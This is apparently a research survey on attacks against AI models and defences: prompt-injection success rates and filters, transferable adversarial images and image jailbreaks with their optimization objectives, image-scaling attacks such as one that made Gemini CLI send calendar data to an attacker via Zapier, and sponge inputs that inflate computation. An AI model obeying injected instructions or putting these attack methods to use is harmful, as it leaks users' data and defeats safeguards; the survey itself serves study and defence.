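Training against attacks works on the same principle as adversarial training for image classifiers, though a language model can now write the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Indirect injections succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models 2.94–3.77% of the time on average. Direct attacks may be easier to resist because the model can identify the text as the user's, whereas an indirect attack arrives in material it needs for its task. OpenAI reports that new training methods made a later model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

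An input filter examines material before the model acts on it. The filter in Anthropic's tests checks tool results and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. It reduced the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without the filter. The filter would therefore help most where an attacker has few attempts or risks detection with each one. Meta combines an input filter with a program that audits the agent's behaviour. According to figures VentureBeat cites, the combination reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

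Reasoning before answering might help a model notice that an instruction came from a document and not from the user, but test results are mixed. When Opus 5 controlled a computer through a graphical interface, reasoning lowered Shade's success rate from 3.57% to 0.18%. In coding tasks against a stronger version of Shade, reasoning raised the rate from 84.9% to 90.9%. Some older comparisons are unreliable because Gray Swan discovered that it had left reasoning on in Claude 5 tests labelled as having it off.

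Zhang and colleagues asked their four models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether a patient was bleeding. In tests on only ten clips, with the false text on screen, these steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The text distorted the models' intermediate observations, so their later reasoning could start from a false description of the video.

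In the cancer study, Clusmann and colleagues tried reminding the model to behave ethically, having a second copy check its answer, and doing both. None of these protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder reduced the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Limiting what the model may do

None of these methods stops every attack. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers therefore also limit the damage a misled model can do. An agent that reads private messages and can send email may leak those messages if it follows an injected instruction. If the software requires the user's approval before sending anything, an agent that follows the instruction still can't leak the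 messages on its own.

Requiring approval for every action would make an agent tedious to use, so Anthropic's coding and browser products can use a classifier that blocks only tool calls it flags as dangerous. Anthropic tested this classifier together with its input filter on 110 browser tasks, with ten attack attempts at each. The safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 2.64% to zero against Fable 5.1, and from 6.04% to 0.09%, or one successful attempt, against Fable 5. The test did not measure each safeguard's separate contribution. It also used a fixed set of attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so new attacks designed to get past both safeguards might still succeed.

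Blocking dangerous actions does not help when the answer itself is harmful, as when a model wrongly describes a scan as healthy. For highly critical medical decisions, Clusmann and colleagues recommend that a human expert check the model's conclusion and take responsibility for it.

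## Whether adversarial images transfer to closed multimodal models, 2023–2026

An attacker with a model's parameters can usually make it write a chosen text by altering an image. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models secret, so an attacker has to build the image using open models and rely on it transferring to the closed ones. Transfer often works between image classifiers, but the published results for closed multimodal models seem to conflict. Images built to make a model break its rules have rarely worked on other models, while those meant to make it describe the wrong thing now work most of the time.

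### Rule-breaking images that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that combined various vision encoders and language models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Suppose there are N requests q₁ to q_N, with harmful answers a₁ to a_N. The attack looks for the image x′ that minimizes

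−[ log p(a₁ | q₁, x′) + … + log p(a_N | q_N, x′) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer when it receives the request and the image. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored how harmful and how useful the actual answers were.

A jailbreak image built on one model always worked on that model and took fewer than 500 gradient steps to find. It failed on all the others, including those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then built images on groups of eight models, because attacking several classifiers at once had greatly improved transfer in 2016. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Javier Rando and colleagues also failed to transfer image jailbreaks in 2024.

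Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between closely related models. They trained four models from the same starting point, three of them with additional data. An image built on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training on the same data also weakened an image's effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

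An adversarial image built using eight close relatives of a target model brought the score on that target near its maximum, with one exception. Most of the related models had learned to use images in a single stage, in which developers trained the language model together with the connector, the small network between it and the image encoder. The target that was the exception had a first stage that trained only the connector. No image transferred to it, although it had started with the same encoder, language model and connector.

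An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. But Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that their failures did not prove transfer impossible, and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

### Making one picture resemble another

In the second kind of attack, the attacker chooses a picture instead of a text. The aim is to make a model describe a source picture x, such as a pizza, as if it were a target picture z, such as an elephant. A vision encoder E turns each picture into a vector, and the attacker looks for a small change to x that moves its vector towards that of z. With K public encoders, the objective is to

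maximize (1/K) · [ cos(E₁(x + δ), E₁(z)) + … + cos(E_K(x + δ), E_K(z)) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine of two vectors, a · b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder represents each image with two numbers and gives the pizza image the vector (1, 0) and the elephant image (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If the perturbation moves the pizza image's vector to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine is 0.8 with the elephant image's vector and 0.6 with the pizza image's original vector.

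This formula does not include a language model, and the attacker does not need to query the closed model while building the image. The attack depends on whether the closed model's encoder, which the attacker has never seen, also places the altered pizza picture near the elephant picture. Later methods match parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, or use captions alongside the target picture.

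### From Bard to GPT-5.6

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested whether adversarial images transfer to Google's chatbot Bard in 2023. Two methods from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, became the usual baselines. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran both methods in January 2026. On the images used to build the perturbations, FOA-Attack succeeded 93.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 85.4% against Gemini 2.0 and 18.0% against Claude 4.5. When the researchers added the same perturbations to new images, the rates fell to about 3%.

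Lu and colleagues tried to make one perturbation per target that would work on any picture, like the universal perturbations that had fooled classifiers in 2016. They built each perturbation on 20 pictures and tested it on 30 others. The success rate against GPT-4o was 61.7%, but it fell to 9.0% when they built each perturbation on only two pictures.

In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extended FOA-Attack, which computes a new perturbation for every picture. The two studies differ in several ways that affect their success rates:

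| | Lu and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 4.5 | Eleven, listed below |
| Perturbation | One per target, used on any picture | One per picture |
| ε, out of 255 | 16, given as an example | 16 |
| Test | 30 new pictures for each of 100 targets | 1,000 pairs of pictures per model |
| Judge | A GPT model compares the captions | GPT-4o compares the captions |
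| Similarity needed for success | Above 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
| Success rate | 61.7%, 56.7% and 15.9%, respectively | 55.7–82.2% |

In both studies, the closed model wrote a caption for the altered picture and another for the target picture, and the judge rated how similar the captions were on a scale from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues compared their attack with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average:

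| Closed model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

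Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported similar success in September in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten closed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. With the same public encoders, M-Attack averaged 36.2% and FOA-Attack 44.0%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested adversarial images through the companies' ordinary browser interfaces, which process uploads in ways an attacker may not know. In one published example, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a panda as a dog. The published examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work despite a real product's image processing, but not how often it does.

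The surrogate model used to make transferable adversarial images evidently need not be a vision-language encoder. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) built its images on ResNet-50, a classifier trained only on labels. The attack aimed to cause any wrong answer, not a specific one. In a test on 100 pictures, its strongest version misled GPT-4o 75% of the time and Claude 3.5 82% of the time when the prompt asked for the main object.

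GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 are several generations old, and results on them are mainly of historical interest. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026. None of the studies covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models, which were the leading models at the end of 2026.

### What the percentages depend on

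An attack can count as a success even if the caption only partly matches the target image. Lu and colleagues' universal perturbations succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, but the average similarity was only 0.27. They also listed three keywords for each target, and GPT-4o's captions contained at least one 52.0% of the time and all three 9.9% of the time. Many of the captions that counted as successes probably mentioned something from the target image without describing the scene.

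The wording of the question also affects the success rate. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* also tested the models with a yes-or-no question about whether each picture was a photo of the correct object. Against GPT-4o, this lowered the success rate of the attack's strongest version from 75% to 57%. Naming the correct object in the question may help the model recognize it.

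Small samples can also give misleading success rates. Jia and colleagues ran some experiments on only 100 image pairs. Across the first six closed models they tested, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on those pairs, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. MPCAttack and another earlier method also did about ten percentage points better on the 100 pairs, so these pairs were apparently easier to attack.

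Results on one generation of a company's models don't predict results on the next. In Lu and colleagues' tests, FOA-Attack succeeded far more often against GPT-4o than against Claude 4.5. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.8 (58.1%) than against GPT-5.5 (35.0%). The two teams used different thresholds and may have used different public encoders, so the reversal can't be attributed to the models alone.

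Compression and filtering weakened the attack only moderately. On the 100 easier pairs, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%, rounding colours to 4 bits lowered it to 77.8%, and a small median filter lowered it to 60.5%. Against the best defence, a neural network called DISCO that tries to remove perturbations, 58.7% of attacks still succeeded. In contrast, earlier decision-based attacks were much less effective when the attacker ignored the preprocessing.

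### Why a wrong description is easier to transfer

The most likely explanation is that the two goals require different things of the model. Any model that can recognize an elephant needs some internal pattern for elephants. Models trained on similar pictures may learn similar patterns, including the fragile but predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues found in classifiers. To change a description, an attacker only needs to add enough of the elephant pattern to the image, and the language model will then base its description on the encoder's output. A jailbreak image has to make the language model answer many different requests that its developers trained it to refuse, and no ordinary picture has this effect.

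Nie and colleagues found some direct evidence of shared patterns. They gave 1,000 captioned photographs to several models and measured whether the models treated the same photographs as similar. The late layers of a public CLIP encoder agreed well with those of the encoders inside two open vision-language models. The researchers could not make this comparison for closed models, but the attack's success suggests that closed models have similar patterns too.

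Transfer seems to be difficult because the image must control the model's exact words, whether or not those words are harmful. Safety training would be a simpler explanation, but Schaeffer and colleagues' results count against it, because their images also failed to transfer to models whose language model had no safety training. They also cite Luke Bailey and colleagues, who built images on two models for purposes other than jailbreaks and could not get them to transfer.

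Schaeffer and colleagues raised another possibility, that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 × 512 picture has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^1,900,000 pictures, compared with roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts in a well-known text attack. An optimizer can therefore find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or even of eight. This can't be the whole explanation, because description attacks also search a huge space and find perturbations that transfer. At ε = 16, each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 picture can take up to 33 levels, which allows about 10^228,000 perturbations.

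### Shared inputs and private vectors

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general explanation. Two models can give the same output for every input but store information differently. For example, one model could turn an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and compute its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. The other could apply the same rotation to both φ(x) and w, which leaves the output unchanged, so any change to x has exactly the same effect on both models' outputs.

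Now suppose the attacker adds a change d directly to the internal vector. The first model's output shifts by w · d, but the second model's shifts by w · (Qd), where Q is the rotation between them. If Q is random and the vectors have H dimensions, the second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. Its average size, as a fraction of the first, is about

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, this is 1.2%, so an attack on one model's internal vectors would have almost no effect on the other.

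Gupta and colleagues argued that an image acts on the language model like a change to its internal vectors, because the encoder and connector turn it into vectors placed directly in the token sequence, whereas text is an input that all the models share. To test this, they built jailbreak texts on pairs of open vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Some texts worked every time on some of these models and never on others. Image jailbreaks also transferred, but only between models whose vectors after the connector were closely aligned.

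The argument that attacks transfer through inputs all the models share works better if applied to each part of the model separately. Applied to whole models, it would imply that altered images transfer, since all the models take pixels as input. Pixels are the vision encoder's ordinary input, and a description attack only has to mislead the encoder. A jailbreak image also has to produce vectors with a precise effect on one particular language model, and those vectors depend on the connector. This would explain why training the connector in a different order stopped transfer between models that were otherwise nearly the same.

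### Encoder or language model

In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan tested which part of a multimodal model matters when it describes images wrongly (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*). They built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different vision encoders. One used the ordinary CLIP encoder, another used FARE, a version of CLIP with additional adversarial training, and two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders trained adversarially from the start.

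The attack was designed to make the captions wrong in any way. The table gives the CIDEr scores of the CLIP and FARE versions at ε = 8/255. CIDEr measures a caption's agreement with captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100.

| Images built on | Score of the CLIP version | Score of the FARE version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 |
| CLIP version | 2.0 | 114.1 |
| FARE version | 44.9 | 19.1 |
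| AdvXL-H version | 111.8 | 96.6 |
| AdvXL-G version | 113.8 | 100.2 |

Malik and colleagues concluded that transfer depends mainly on the vision encoder and that sharing a language model contributes little. The clearest evidence is how the CLIP version scored on images built on other versions with the same language model. Images built on FARE, which is derived from CLIP, lowered its score by almost two thirds, while those built on the AdvXL encoders lowered it by only 10–12%.

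The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Images built on the CLIP version hardly affected the FARE version, but FARE's training to resist such images may explain this better than any difference between the encoders. Malik and colleagues also reported strong transfer within the AdvXL pair, but the captioning results don't support this. Images built on AdvXL-H lowered the caption score of the AdvXL-G version by about 14%, less than the 18% drop for the FARE version.

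Schaeffer and colleagues had found that sharing a vision encoder made no difference to transfer, which seems to contradict Malik and colleagues. The attacks' different goals can account for this. An attack that distorts the encoder's vectors will produce wrong captions with almost any language model that relies on them, but a jailbreak depends on how a particular language model responds to those vectors.

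This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies tried both goals on the same closed models. The jailbreak experiments also predate the 2026 description attacks and used simpler methods, so better methods might narrow the gap.

An adversarial image can do harm without a jailbreak if it makes a model misdescribe the picture. Nie and colleagues got unsafe pictures past content moderation this way. They also found that letting a model reason for longer was not a reliable defence and could strengthen the attack.

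### Encoders that resist attack

If the weakness lies mainly in the vision encoder, developers can try to make the encoder more resistant. FARE trains CLIP on adversarial images while keeping its output vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so that developers can swap it into an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP limits how resistant the encoder can become. They instead trained the rest of LLaVA to work with encoders that had already undergone large-scale adversarial training.

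They then attacked each version with full knowledge of its parameters, using a strong variant of PGD at ε = 8/255 on 500 pictures from each of six datasets. The table gives average caption scores on two datasets and average accuracy in answering questions about pictures on the other four:

| Vision encoder and training | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack |
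|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Small encoder, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then end-to-end adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CLIP, then end-to-end adversarial training | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6% | 0% |

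AdvXLCLIP-L is about the same size as the CLIP encoder but was adversarially trained on a very large set of web images and captions. It performed much better than FARE under attack and nearly as well as CLIP on unaltered images. AdvXL-G had similar training, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet labels, and did somewhat worse. Malik and colleagues concluded that learning from images and text together matters more than encoder size.

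In end-to-end adversarial training, the developer attacks the whole vision-language model and trains it on the altered images. This helped a little when the encoder was already resistant to attack. It made the model with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse at everything, presumably because the language model was learning from vectors that the attack had scrambled. Even with a resistant encoder, training only the connector and language model worked best. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

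Some developers combine several vision encoders to capture finer detail, but this can undo the protection that a robust encoder provides. Under a weaker attack at the same ε, a model with only AdvXL-G scored 75.6 on one captioning dataset. When Malik and colleagues added the ordinary CLIP encoder, the score fell to 10.9, because an attacker only needed to mislead the weaker encoder.

They also tested transfer with adversarial images built on several ordinary encoders at ε = 16/255. Each version described 100 of these images, and GPT-4 judged whether the description named the main object. Versions with AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10–12% more accurate than the closest resistant alternatives. Closed models face this kind of attack, but the test covered only open ones.

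For developers who can't replace the encoder, Malik and colleagues tried adding random noise to each picture before the model processes it. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the resistant models and hardly changed performance on unaltered pictures. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, but it failed against adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the system.

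## Image resizing in commercial AI assistants, 2025–2026

Many newer vision-language models accept images of varying sizes, unlike the classifiers that Xiao and colleagues misled in 2019. But the products built around these models still shrink large uploads, often to save computing power, so image-scaling attacks are not obsolete.

The attack can also do more harm than it used to, because an AI assistant may follow a hidden sentence as an instruction, whereas a classifier could only return a wrong label. If the assistant can send email or open a calendar, the hidden sentence can cause it to do so.

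### The calendar demonstration

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, described large images with hidden instructions that became legible only after a product shrank the images. The attack worked on several Google products: Gemini's website and API, Gemini CLI (a command-line version of the assistant), Vertex AI Studio (a website for developers) and Google Assistant on an Android phone. It also worked on Genspark, another company's AI assistant.

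In the most serious case, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. The program showed no preview, so the user could not see that the shrunken version contained instructions. The model followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that lets AI models take actions in thousands of other apps. Vertex AI Studio displayed the picture, but at full size, so even a careful user would not have seen the instructions.

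Each resizing method requires a differently built image, so Trail of Bits first had to work out how each product resized pictures, much as Sitawarin and colleagues had done with classifiers. The firm believes many other products are vulnerable. It published no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

### A setting that skipped confirmation

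The calendar leak also depended on a Gemini CLI setting called "trust". Gemini CLI connects to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to tools. It normally asks the user before running such a tool, but "trust" turns off these confirmations for a whole service. Gemini CLI's documentation lists the setting as off by default and advises using it "cautiously and only for servers you completely control". According to Trail of Bits, however, Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI turned it on.

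By September 2026, Zapier's setup instructions no longer included this option, so Gemini CLI should ask before using Zapier's tools. Users can still choose "always allow" when it asks, which has much the same effect. *Trusted Folders*, another page of Gemini CLI's documentation, describes a stricter mode for folders the user has not marked as trusted. In this mode, the program always asks before running a tool and does not connect to MCP services.

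Google has also described general protections against prompt injection in Gemini. The assistant does not display images from external addresses, which attackers can use to extract data, and it checks for suspicious links. Neither protection would have stopped the calendar leak, because the attack sent the data out through a tool the model had permission to use. These measures all limit what a misled model can do. It is unclear whether Google has changed how its products resize images.

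Most individual users can no longer use Gemini CLI as Trail of Bits tested it. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, and Google directed those users to Antigravity, a newer family of products. Google (2026) kept Gemini CLI available to organizations with a Standard or Enterprise licence and to customers with paid API keys. The 2025 results may not apply to Antigravity.

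### An adaptive attack with weak evidence

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (December 2025) tried to automate the image-resizing attack. Their attacker can only send pictures to a model and read its responses. A program makes small changes to a picture, checks whether the response has moved closer to the attacker's goal, and repeats this up to 50 times. They tested it on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 pictures. The attack succeeded in 87 or 91 of 100 trials, depending on the search method.

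These figures are weak evidence of an image-scaling attack. Such attacks normally depend heavily on the resizing method, but the success rate was nearly the same for every method (86–92%). The changes to the images may have caused errors even at full size, and Zeeshan and Satti report no test without shrinking. They also counted unintended classifications as successes, so a success did not require the model to follow a hidden instruction.

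The paper calls the changes imperceptible but reports no test with human viewers. The average distortion corresponds to a typical change of 18–22 steps out of 255 per colour value, more than the maximum of 16 that many recent attacks allow. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt, but neither figure appears in the results.

### Inferring how a product prepares images

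*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker who can send images and questions, but sees only the text of the model's answers, can learn how a product prepares its images. The attack recovered the type of resizing and the patch size, which is the width of the squares into which the vision encoder divides an image.

The method relies on the encoder's difficulty in detecting edges that run exactly between two patches. The encoder can easily represent an edge that crosses a patch, but when the edge falls on a boundary, the patch on each side looks plain. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", where tokens hide the individual letters. They asked models a simple question that depended on seeing edges, and varied the scale of the pictures. Accuracy dropped whenever the edges lined up with the patch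 boundaries, and the spacing of these drops revealed the patch size.

The results indicated that GPT-4o resized every image to one fixed size, while GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 used variable sizes. The researchers could check their answers for the open Qwen models against the published settings. They estimated that a small run would cost $10–50 per model.

Knowing the preprocessing makes it possible to attack one product and spare another. Let t_A be the target's preprocessing and t_B the other product's. For a surrogate model f and a chosen label y′, the attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

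L(f(t_A(x + δ)), y′) − α · L(f(t_B(x + δ)), y′)

where α sets the weight of the second goal. The first term rewards perturbations that work after the target's resizing, and the second penalizes those that also work after the other product's. Hu and colleagues used several surrogates and 1,000 pictures, with ε = 8/255. The table gives the share of pictures that received the attacker's chosen label:

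| Attack designed for | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither product in particular | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

The improvement was modest, and Claude 3.7 still resisted most of the attacks designed for it. The inference depends on the product not cropping pictures and keeping square ones square. It may fail if the product uses several sizes or resizes at random, and the researchers suggest random preprocessing as a defence. It also could not distinguish two products with identical preprocessing.

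### Text that appears in a small copy

In November 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested an attack that does not require knowing how the product resizes images (*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, 2026). They used an image generator to blend text into textured scenes such as dense foliage or woven fabric. At full size the texture obscures the letters, but shrinking the picture removes the fine detail and leaves the letters' coarse shapes.

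They showed 300 such pictures to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if the model did not report the text in the 512 × 512 original but did report it in a smaller copy:

| Size of the smaller copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack therefore works well only when software discards nearly all of the picture's pixels. A 64 × 64 copy has 1.6% of the pixels of a 512 × 512 original, but the phone model LFM2-VL, for example, would not shrink an original of that size. The criterion also covers only the models' output, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people would overlook the text at full size.

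They then placed the pictures on web pages and had AI agents use the pages. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% for a baseline, but took an action related to it in 4.0%, compared with 2.3%. For GPT-4o, the reporting rate rose from 12.7% to 30.3% and the action rate from 1.7% to 3.7%. Each agent was tested on 300 cases, so the two agents acted in five and six more cases than the baseline. Trail of Bits, in contrast, tailored its images to each product, so these low action rates do not show how often its attack would work.

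### Closing the gap between user and model

The most direct protection against image-scaling attacks is to avoid shrinking images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead, so that the model receives the same pixels the user sees. This removes the mismatch that the attacks exploit, but it is inconvenient because many phone photographs would exceed the limit. If an app shrank them automatically before uploading, the mismatch would return unless the user saw the smaller version.

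Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer resizing method. Its advice is more cautious than the findings of Quiring and colleagues, whose tests showed that averaging every pixel prevented attackers from hiding a whole picture. But averaging does not remove coarse shapes like those in Zhao and colleagues' pictures. In a separate test on an open Qwen model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with averaging. Blurring, JPEG compression and a median filter also made no significant difference.

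Trail of Bits recommends that products that must shrink images show the user what the model will receive, even in command-line tools. A preview doesn't remove the mismatch between the original image and the processed one, but it lets the user notice it. This works only if the preview includes any separate tiles and thumbnail, and if someone looks at it. Checking is realistic for a single uploaded picture but less so when an agent opens hundreds of web pages on its own.

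A preview also can't reveal text that people can't see at any size. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* ("A seemingly blank picture is a complete command for AI"), reports on InkJect, an attack by the security company DeepKeep. The picture looks blank to a person, as its preview probably would, but it contains an instruction that can lead a model to create an extra administrator account.

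ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, makes the comparison automatically. It has a model read the full-size picture and nine smaller copies, and rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the full-size version. On 70 attack pictures, it reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers retrained the attack once against the detector, the success rate on 40 new pictures was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

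ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The attack success rates depend on how strict the judge is about whether the model has recovered the text, and under a stricter judge the rate in the first test fell from 15.7% to 5.7%. Each picture requires ten readings, and the researchers did not measure the delay this causes.

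### Limiting the damage

Trail of Bits recommends, above all, requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This doesn't remove the mismatch between the image the user sees and the resized one the model receives, and the model may still try to follow the hidden instruction. But the calendar data would have stayed in the account if Gemini CLI had asked before sending it and the user had refused. Confirmation also protects against instructions hidden in other ways, such as in invisible characters or faint print.

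The protection from approval prompts depends on the user's attention. Someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may approve a harmful one, or choose "always allow" to stop the interruptions. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, suggests a stricter design, the action selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. It also warns that other preprocessing steps, including audio conversion, could reveal hidden instructions.

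### Use by criminals

No criminal use of image resizing against AI assistants appears to have been documented. The closest known case involves hidden instructions in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Criminals have little reason to work out how a product resizes images if they can hide an instruction in the text of an email.

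## Inputs that make a model slow or costly, 2020–2026

An attacker may also leave a model's answer correct but make the model do much more computation to produce it, which can drain a phone's battery, raise an operator's bill or keep other users waiting. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the usual way of overloading a server, which is to flood it with traffic. In a latency attack, a single request of ordinary size causes an extraordinary amount of computation, so limits on the number or size of requests may not catch it.

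### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. They called inputs that exploit this difference "sponge examples" and described two ways such inputs work.

One way to slow a model down is to make it process longer sequences. With a common English vocabulary, the word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, but one typo turns it into 7. Researchers estimate that the largest part of a translation model's computation grows with the number of input tokens multiplied by the number of output tokens. Doubling the input tokens and making the translation ten times as long would therefore require about 20 times as much computation.

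The other way is to reduce the number of zeros inside the network. Many networks replace negative intermediate values with zero, and some specialized chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces this saving. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros, so these inputs have little effect on their energy use.

To find sponge examples, the researchers started with random inputs, measured the cost of each, and repeatedly recombined and altered the most expensive ones. This requires no gradients. The table gives the energy that a graphics processor used for very short texts, as a multiple of its use for natural text of the same length:

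| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| English–French translation | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| English–German translation, 2016 model | 1.6 | 27.8 |
| English–German translation, 2018 model | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| English–Russian translation | 2.8 | 26.4 |

The often-quoted factor of 30 applies to the most vulnerable translators, not to language models in general. Sponge examples also had much less effect on a translator other than the one they were built for, raising its energy use 1.8–2.8 times.

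Image classifiers were much harder to slow down, because they take pictures of a fixed size and return one label. Attacks could only reduce the number of zero activations, which raised energy use by 1–3% on a simulated chip that skips calculations with zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later achieved a similar effect with simpler images that took a fraction of the time to compute. The effect is larger in spiking networks, which do most of their work only when a unit fires. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Gu and colleagues report that sponge inputs made for individual recordings raised the number of operations in such networks by a factor of 1.5–2.6.

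Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft Azure's translation service, about which they knew only how long it took to respond. The slowest 50-character inputs they found raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. Repeating an input often got a fast response, probably because the service had stored the earlier result. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft.

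### Delaying the stop token

A chat model runs once for every token it writes. It finishes when it produces a special stop token or reaches the operator's length limit. An attacker can therefore make an answer costly just by making the stop token unlikely, without controlling what else the model writes.

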